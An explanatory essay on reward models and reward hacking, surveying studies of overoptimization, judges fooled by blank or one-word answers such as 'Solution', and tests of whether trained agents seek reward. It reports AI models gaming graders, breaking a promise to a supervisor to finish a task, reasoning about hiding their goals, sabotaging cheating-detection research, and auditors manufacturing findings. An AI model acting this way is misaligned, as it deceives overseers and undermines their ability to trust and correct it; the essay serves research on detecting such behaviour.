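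The models also differed in their top choice, which was "Unconditional love" for five of them, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. A high ranking for "Sports bra" that appears in only one of ten similarly trained models is more likely to be a quirk of that model than something it learned about human preferences.

### Freedom and love

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. The 2025 study found signs that this earlier training affects the reward model's scores. For example, common English words tended to score higher than rare ones, although a word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer.

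In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the difference is about the things themselves rather than the style of the reply.

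The researchers found the same split in the underlying language models, before any training on human choices. When they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stopped narrowing. Making it small took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between either family and models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developer had used a method that may preserve more of the original language model.

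This finding looks more like a value than any other from single tokens, because it holds across many wordings and reverses when it should. Yet it can't have come from the people who made the comparisons, because both families learned from the same choices. People compare full-length answers and seldom one-word ones, so their choices give little evidence about whether "freedom" should rank above "love". Where the comparisons give no clear ranking, the preference seems to come from the earlier training text.

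### Past the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of what happens when developers optimize too hard against a reward model. The experiments used the GPT-3 family of language models. The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of its choices. They then optimized answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

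They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n drafts and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had drifted from the original policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

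The constants α and β differ between the methods and between proxies. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. Measuring distance relative to each curve's own peak removes the constants:

| Distance, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
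| 3 | −300% | −30% |

At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost everything it gained, and reinforcement learning has lost about two-fifths of its peak gain. But best-of-n rarely gets that far. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts, and the gain is 1.25. With 60,000 drafts, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the gain would still be 1.16. Reaching twice the peak distance would take about 200 billion drafts. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from an already altered policy.

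In one example from Gao and colleagues, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Its first ten drafts included the correct answer, "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. After 100 drafts, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about a tornado, with 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. After 30,000 drafts, it was a pothole, with 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the sponge. It is itself only a rough substitute for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out errors that come from the difference between the two.

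If the proxy were just the gold score plus normally distributed error, as in the earlier arithmetic, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score, so the expected gold score would not peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, in which optimized answers leave the range where the proxy was accurate. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

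*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but had no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found one. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the highest gain they could reach grew roughly in line with

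√(log M)

This quantity grows very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to it, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by 40%, and doubling the gain would take about 130 billion comparisons. The same pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the gold model's choices.

Aouad and colleagues' theory also limits how far to optimize. The KL divergence that a developer allows should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, the divergence is roughly log n − 1, so the number of drafts, n, should grow at most roughly in proportion to M. The team tested best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. They did not train a policy, and their judge was still a model.

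### Blank answers that pass

Developers increasingly use a general-purpose language model as the judge. It receives a question, the correct answer and a policy's response, and marks the response correct or incorrect. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning or result after them. The judge kept marking these responses correct, even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

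The researchers then gave such responses to a range of judges. The table shows how often four of these judges accepted an empty response to questions on many subjects.

| Response | Qwen2.5-72B | LLaMA3-70B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 49.7% | 76.8% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| ":" | 49.2% | 77.2% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 67.0% | 73.0% | 28.9% | 0.5% |
| "Solution" | 69.2% | 69.6% | 22.2% | 0.9% |

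These are clearly errors by the standard the judges were given, because a blank space doesn't match any correct answer. Asking a judge to reason step by step before deciding did not reliably help, nor did taking a majority vote. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped a lot. Perhaps a judge that sees a question followed by "Solution" starts to solve the problem itself and then grades its own answer.

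Some later judges are much harder to fool. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of meaningless answer. A Qwen model released in 2026 accepted essentially only one kind, and a small judge built for checking answers accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems.

Ordinary reward models have similar weaknesses, but these may differ from model to model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored badly, since the disagreement suggested that the first model might be wrong. A 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork rewarded answers that merely repeated the question. One Nemotron model, from the chip company NVIDIA, rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a larger one rewarded text without punctuation. Neither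 Nemotron model made the other's mistake. Human judges confirmed the error in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on the model.

### How far retraining repairs the fault

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judges by adding examples of the fault to the training data. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it incorrect. A typical example was a statement that solving the problem requires finding the average. After training on these and 160,000 ordinary examples, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted none of the empty responses in the table. They had kept all the test strings out of the training data, so the judge had not just memorized them.

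The repair for opening sentences also worked on bare punctuation and in other subjects. But on one set of open-ended questions, a larger retrained judge still accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time. The smaller judge's verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's, so it had not simply become stricter about everything. Zhao and colleagues did not test empty phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

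Bukharin and colleagues added only about 1,000 of their adversarial answers to the reward model's training data, each paired with a normal answer labeled as better. After two rounds of attack and retraining, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. Their best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was delaying the decline. Adding more adversarial answers made the results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar. The method also misses any answer that fools both reward models.

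A reward model may also score good answers too low, and a search for the highest score will never find these. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, looked for both kinds of error. To find undervalued answers, they started with a policy that writes good ones. At each step, they chose from its most likely next tokens the one that the reward model scored lowest, while also giving some weight to fluency. To find overvalued answers, they started with a policy trained to write bad ones and chose the tokens that scored highest.

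They corrected the errors they found and retrained the reward model. On average, the retrained model was better at handling four changes it had not specifically trained on: padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelt harmful words. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same. These changes are a milder test than a full search for a new weakness, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform against a policy that trains on it for a long time.

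Blocking a single loophole is less effective. In four training runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one kind of meaningless answer, and in every run the policy came to exploit another kind. Compared with the results of Zhao and colleagues, this suggests that a repair lasts longer when it changes how the judge treats a whole class of answers. In both studies, however, the researchers already knew which class to look for.

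### The scorer and the policy

A reward model takes no actions, so we can't test what it wants by seeing which answers it chooses to read or what it gives up to get them. A high score for "LOVE" shows how the model rates "LOVE" as a reply to one question, not that the model wants love or wants to read about it. Retraining can't show whether an underlying preference would have survived better information, because it changes the scores directly.

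Nor can we read off from the highest-scoring answers what a policy trained on the scores will do. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer that the policy has produced at least once. Lyu and colleagues put this into a formula:

exposure = how often the policy writes the answer × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a policy generates 256 answers in each training step. The judge wrongly rewards one meaningless answer 90% of the time, but the policy generates it only once in 1,000 answers. The judge wrongly rewards another 60% of the time, and the policy generates it once in 100. The first earns about 0.23 undeserved rewards per step and the second about 1.5, so the policy will probably learn the second, even though the judge is more likely to reward the first when it appears.

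To test this, Lyu and colleagues gave a small policy a tendency to write various meaningless answers, then trained it with different judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first answer it used to do this had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. The answer that collected rewards first had the advantage, though in a few runs it was later replaced by one the judge accepted more often.

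The policies exploited the judges only on hard problems. Training compared each answer with seven others to the same problem. When a policy rarely solved a problem, a meaningless answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforced it much more than it would have if several correct answers had also been rewarded.

Without the added tendency, the policy hardly ever found the loopholes. In one run against a judge known to be exploitable, only 5 of its 76,800 answers exploited a loophole, and it never came to rely on them. The judge had the same weaknesses as before, but they had almost no effect on what the policy learned. A much more capable policy might find them by itself, and one that reasons about its judge might look for them.

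When a policy learns to answer every hard problem with "{", researchers can't determine why from the judge's scores. The policy may be choosing "{" because it expects a reward, or training may just have given it a habit of writing it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change what earns the reward and watch what the policy does next.

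## Reward hacking and what trained agents pursue

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests might write a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. The agent may be pursuing reward, or it may be pursuing passed tests because they went together with reward in training. Training may also have left it with a habit of writing such programs without any goal.

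All three explanations fit the agent's behaviour until something changes:

| What changes | It wants reward | It wants tests to pass | It has a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that its reward no longer depends on the tests | stops | carries on | carries on |
| Its usual trick stops working | tries another | tries another | repeats the trick |

The first row is a version of the knowledge test, and the second row blocks the usual route, as in the cost test. Real agents can be a mixture, and an agent can also do badly because it has misjudged its situation. Misjudgement is easiest to recognize when the agent's goal is clear, as in Go.

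### Strange positions in Go

KataGo, a program that learned Go mostly by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that this adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary is not a good Go player, but it wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A strong human player learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat top programs.

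This is a clear example of the error reading, because the ring is an unfamiliar input that KataGo badly misjudges. Nobody concludes that KataGo's objective is to lose, since it beats other opponents by many different routes, which is the kind of evidence that establishes an objective. Making rings doesn't seem to be its objective either, since it doesn't go out of its way to build them in ordinary games.

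Correcting the error has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Since an error can survive this much correction, a response that survives retraining in the knowledge test is not necessarily a preference.

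Unlike KataGo, which achieved nothing in the games it lost, the CoinRun agent still reliably reached the end of the level after the researchers moved the coin. It ran past the coin, its only source of reward, to get there, so it was not seeking reward either. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

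### A planted objective

Researchers seldom know a language model's objective in advance, so some have planted one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and left out the other five.

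The researchers had reinforced 47 of the behaviours in training, and the model knew about the remaining five only from reading. The finished model acted on those five as well. Habits formed in training would account for only the 47, so the simplest explanation is that the model had learned to aim for high scores and used what it had read to work out how to get them.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the network's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it. The exercise shows that a model can pursue high scores while hiding that it does so, and that investigators can sometimes detect this. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, because the researchers built this one on purpose.

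Developers now train AI systems to do this kind of investigation. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit other models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. After training, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. In their first two attempts, a judge scored each investigation by itself, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, and including models with no planted behaviour kept false alarms rare.

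The failed auditors hacked their reward, but it is unclear what they were pursuing. They may have been seeking the judge's approval, or training may have reinforced an alarmist style that happened to score well.

### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

It is natural to assume that an agent trained on reward will come to want reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against this. The argument starts from what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the training program changes the policy's internal settings θ after each action by

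Δθ = η · (R − b) · ∂ log π(a | x) / ∂θ

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation x, R is the reward that followed, b is a typical reward for comparison, and η sets the step size. The last factor is the direction to move the settings to make the action more likely. Reward appears only as a multiplier that determines how far the settings move and whether the action becomes more or less likely, so the agent does not have to perceive it.

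A cleaning robot might earn a reward of 1 each time a sensor registers rubbish in the bin. Covering the sensor would earn 100, but as long as the robot never does so, the 100 doesn't enter the training updates, and training doesn't teach the robot to pursue it. If the robot does cover the sensor later in training, the updates will strengthen whatever led it to do so. That might be a thought about what the sensor reads, or only a tendency to lean on things near the bin. The reward is 100 in both cases, so you can't tell from its size which one training strengthened.

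Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. To qualify, an agent trained to eat pizza would have to prefer the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. The CoinRun agent would fail this test. Because the test is based on choices, an agent could pass it without any internal representation of reward.

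Frequent reward hacking does not refute Turner's argument. Finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test results into a program, is different from seeking the largest possible reward. Turner later limited the claim to policy-gradient training in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. Even so, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of training methods, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Some agents, for instance, choose between plans by predicting the reward each would bring.

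*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that fall within Turner's limits. The researchers used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and added a reward modelled on bodily needs. This rewarded the agents for relieving a need, up to a fixed total, but they could also relieve the need directly, without doing their task. In both tasks tried, the agents relieved their needs without solving the task, and they did worse at it than agents without the added reward.

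This behavior fits a habit better than a desire for reward. Solving the task was the optimal choice at every setting tested, so an agent that was good at maximizing its total reward would have solved it. These agents had settled into something that gave reward early and easily. Adding a modest penalty for relieving the need restored performance on the task. However, a penalty during training changes what training reinforces, so this result doesn't show how much a trained agent would give up for relief.

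### How unrewarded traits spread

If reward only strengthens whatever led to it, traits that merely accompany success should spread too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for this. Let s be 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for answers that don't, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies an answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

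ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance on the right is positive if answers with the trait gain more probability than average. This covariance term is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next.

Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones are correct. Training rewards only correctness. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.7.

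| Answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 40% | 48% |
| Long and wrong | 10% | 7% |
| Short and correct | 20% | 24% |
| Short and wrong | 30% | 21% |

The share of long answers rises from 50% to 55%, although nobody rewarded length. If a model went on to write ever longer answers, it might seem to have come to value length.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the hints were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The model earned reward for the correct answer whether or not it matched the hint. They measured how often a wrong hint pulled the model towards the wrong answer. Over 100 training steps, the summed covariances closely matched the measured change in this tendency.

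(Their opening example, the long-tailed widowbird, fits the idea less well. In a 1982 experiment, males with artificially lengthened tails had more success in mating. The tail itself therefore brought success, which makes it more like a superstimulus than a trait that merely accompanied fitness.)

The formula applies to any measurable trait, including a tendency to reason about the grader, meaning whatever scores the model's work. *Physics of RL*, which presents a simplified mathematical model, suggests that varied training should strengthen this tendency. Suppose a policy is a million times more likely to follow a local habit than to reason about what the grader rewards, both work equally well, and each round of training triples the weight of whatever worked. After 14 rounds in one environment, the ratio is still a million to one. If the 14 rounds are instead spread over 14 environments,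 each with its own habit, the weight of each habit triples only once. Reasoning about the grader works in every environment, so its weight triples 14 times, making it about 1.6 times as likely as the local habit in each environment.

This arithmetic favours reward-seeking because it assumes that habits never carry over from one environment to another. The essay's own model has a different form, in which multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking.

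Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favours reward-seeking. If it does, Turner's argument is compatible with the worry about reward-seeking, because reward doesn't have to become a policy's goal, but varied training may select for policies that do have that goal. More varied training, the usual remedy for a goal like the CoinRun agent's, might then encourage reward-seeking.

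### From hacking to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that as a language model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. They had given the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments taken from Anthropic's own training of its models. When they asked it to help write code for research on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned privately about hiding them.

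A general shift in character seems to explain the model's behavior better than reward-seeking does. Reward-seeking could explain why the model sabotaged a cheating detector, since a good detector would reduce its reward. It doesn't explain why the model also cooperated with people who had harmful aims, which brought it no reward.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same in both versions, so reward alone did not determine what the model learned. Perhaps each successful cheat without permission also strengthened a disposition to break rules, while cheating with permission strengthened only a willingness to cheat where it is allowed. This supports Turner's view that the effect of reward depends on what led the model to act. It also means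 misconduct after reward hacking is poor evidence of reward-seeking in particular.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment so far at Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they changed a model's beliefs about what earns reward and tested whether its behaviour changed to match. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is stricter than Turner's test in one way, because it excludes agents that have no concept of a grader.

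The researchers trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated some preference of the grader as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so that a model could not just imitate the behaviour. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt instead, because models may recognize a test. In one example, a model decided to side with users, which looked like loyalty to them, but its stated reason was that graders would reward that choice.

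Early attempts ran into a problem. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and begins to use it. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore gave each model two opposed beliefs, for example that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on the reverse and compared the two:

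gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. A fixed habit of using double quotes raises both rates equally, so it doesn't change the gap.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right loyalty every time. The copy loyal to the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the copy loyal to users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this happened because that copy had learned its loyalty less well than the others and the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but the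 method may still overstate loyalty to graders.

They then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, all before any safety training. For each stage they trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. In conflicts between two of the others, the gap between them changed little.

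The rise may occur just because later versions absorb the documents better. The flat results for the other pairings only partly rule this out. If an early version already leaned slightly towards the grader and treated everyone else equally, better absorption would widen the gap for the grader and leave the other gaps near zero. The researchers considered this and several other explanations and concluded that none could adequately account for the rise.

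A second experiment tested a more serious choice than how to use quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

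| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A late version that aimed only to finish tasks, or did so by any means out of habit, should have broken its promise about equally often in both conditions. One that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership should have shown the opposite of the observed pattern. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model recalled that leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, made the promise and broke it. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

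The documents also had effects unrelated to the grader. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they discussed honesty so much. Either rate alone is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing the two conditions gives better evidence.

The method also helps distinguish a habit of cheating from a response to beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Averaged over three pairings, the gap in favour of the grader's preferred way of writing loops was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. A habit of cheating on tests has nothing to do with how loops are written, so that version had apparently learned something broader. Models trained to cheat can differ greatly in how much they respond to beliefs about the grader.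 For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

Not every model trained with reinforcement learning shows the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this stage of training. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so the finding limits how far the o3 result generalizes but casts little doubt on the result itself.

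### Following a number on a screen

Deployed agents can often see a measure of their own success, such as an account balance or a sales dashboard. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained language models in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment with a display showing the model what it stood to gain. On kinds of tasks they had not trained on, the models pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the task itself. When the researchers changed what the display rewarded, the models pursued the new target. Models trained without a display stayed honest.

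Che and Wu studied models trained only on harmless tasks about money. The models always chose the safe action, except when a display showed a reward for an unsafe one. When the researchers hid the display, the models went back to the safe action. Che and Wu found this in models of several sizes and families, and call it "reward-channel addiction".

The models followed the display to new actions, which rules out a habit of taking particular actions. But this doesn't show that they wanted reward, because the display may have become a goal in its own right, as the end of the level did in CoinRun. A test could distinguish these explanations by giving a model good reason to believe that the display was broken and that its reward now depended on something it couldn't see. The model would then ignore the display if it wanted reward, but would still chase a high number on the screen if that was its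 goal. "Addiction" also suggests a conflict with what the model would choose on reflection, which needs separate evidence.

### When a hack is evidence of reward-seeking

Repeated cheating adds little evidence about a model's objective. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. Three models cheated in this setting, and each played 20 such series. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. The paper calls hacking "addictive", but a model that has found the answers can look in the same place in the next game. It would do so if its objective were to win at Wordle or to get reward, or if it tended to repeat whatever was already in its memory.

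Varied hacks are more informative. An agent that finds new loopholes in unfamiliar environments, and replaces one when it closes, probably has an aim, though that aim could still be passing tests or winning games. A hack becomes good evidence of reward-seeking when the agent drops it on learning that it no longer earns reward and switches to whatever it now believes does, even against the wishes of its users and developers. The late o3 version and the model that Marks and colleagues built came close to this, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its trained behavior when that behavior no longer earned reward.

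Evidence from inside a network can support such a finding. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that researchers training Claude Fable 5 found internal signals that represented the grader. When they suppressed these signals, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Part of its success therefore depended on representing the grader, which a simple habit would not require. Suppressing a signal can disrupt other things too, so a lower score alone would be weaker evidence than a change in which actions the model took.

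Even a model that passes all these tests may not value reward for its own sake. It might want high scores because they keep its developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking. To tell them apart, researchers could convince a model that a score is real but will have no effect on its training or its future. A model that values scores for their own sake would still try for a high one, but a model that was only protecting itself would have no reason to.

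## Inputs optimized for a language model's stated preferences

Language models, unlike gull chicks, can answer when asked which of two things they prefer. Researchers can therefore search for the input a model says it likes most, then check whether its other behaviour also changes. The study of euphorics by Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety is the most direct experiment so far on whether a superstimulus reveals a preference.

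### Fitting utilities to choices

Ren and colleagues began with ordinary experiences. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how the researchers gave a model two conversation transcripts, labelled as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers collected such choices from 56 models, using images and audio clips as well as conversations.

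They then gave each experience a utility, a number that is higher the more the model prefers the experience. Models don't always choose consistently, so each utility has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that the model chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below z. Suppose A has a mean of 1.5 and B a mean of 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose A 84% of the time. If both standard deviations were twice as large, it would choose A only 69% of the time.

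As with reward-model scores, only differences matter here, so Ren and colleagues used a further technique to find a zero point between good experiences and bad ones. These are some of their results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Kind of conversation | Utility |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
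| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User trying to get round the model's safety training | −1.63 |

Being able to calculate such numbers is not in itself evidence of a preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token, its choice follows exactly the logit formula used for reward models, with the network's scores for the possible answers as the utilities. This is true even of a network that nearly always answers "A". Evidence of a preference comes from consistency across many choices, and models' choices are not always consistent. The same paper found that fitted preferences can change with the order of the options and with which other options are available, and *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that rewording a question often changed the answer.

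Ren and colleagues' fitted utilities predicted 84.6% of choices in a test on twelve open models. A simple calculation from each model's internal activity predicted 82.9%. Williams notes that this activity came before the model received the question about happiness, so the information needed to rank the experiences was already there.

### Making euphorics

For text, the researchers used reinforcement learning to produce passages that a model would choose over alternatives in a hypothetical comparison. An example from the Center for AI Safety for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze, sound of children's laughter nearby" and goes on to mention freshly baked bread, a cup of tea and good friends.

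For images, the researchers started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted 256-by-256-pixel pictures to raise the model's preference for them. The method resembles activation maximization, which instead raises the activity of one unit. In one search described in *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, a guide to the study, the picture's utility started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5.

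The third kind of euphoric is a soft prompt. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt consists of lists that an optimizer has chosen directly, so they need not match any word. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the optimizer adjusts the soft prompt z to minimize the average of

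−log p(y | x, z)

Here y is the desired response to an input x, and the model's parameters stay fixed. For a euphoric, the desired response is to prefer the option that contains the soft prompt. People can't read a soft prompt, so it is hard to say what, if anything, a model that prefers one has mistaken it for.

### Effects beyond the choices

*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that euphoric images shifted models' self-reports and tone and made them less likely to end a conversation. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that self-ratings rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a scale where 5 means "slightly happy" and 7 means "very happy".

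The guide also describes a ranking of 30 images together with 644 short texts. The euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". Performance on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not fall noticeably. This rules out general confusion, but the model could still be making a specific error, as KataGo did when it misjudged rings of stones despite playing superb Go.

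In another experiment, a model repeatedly chose one of four options and then saw a picture from the set assigned to that option. One set contained euphorics, one contained pleasant natural pictures, and one contained unpleasant natural pictures. The fourth contained "dysphorics", which the researchers made by reversing the method to produce pictures that models would dislike. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three versions of Qwen chose the euphorics 61%, 82% and 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The researchers caution against research on dysphorics without strong support from the research community.

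This result is hard to explain as a reflex, because the model chose before it saw the next picture and so had to use what it had learned about the options. Models also tend to repeat whatever is already in their input, but that would favour whichever option they picked first, not euphorics in particular.

### Kittens in the noise

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety describes euphorics as revealing "alien preferences", such as favoring a cozy afternoon over curing cancer, and warns that blindly maximizing what AI systems prefer is unlikely to produce outcomes people want.

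For the images, misreading seems the more likely explanation. Models described kittens, baby pandas, and a garden with deer and butterflies in pictures that people see only as noise. A model that makes such mistakes may still have ordinary preferences.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the euphorics scored higher than natural pictures, and a picture that passed for a photograph of kittens should score about the same as the photograph. Perhaps the noise activates the model's kitten detector more strongly than any real kitten does, or suggests kittens, pandas, hearts and smiling faces all at once, much as the features of the red rod added up for gull chicks. The noise may also act directly on whatever the model uses to compare options. Researchers could give the model its own description of the picture, or a realistic picture based on that description. If these scored nearly as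 high as the noise, the content would explain most of the appeal.

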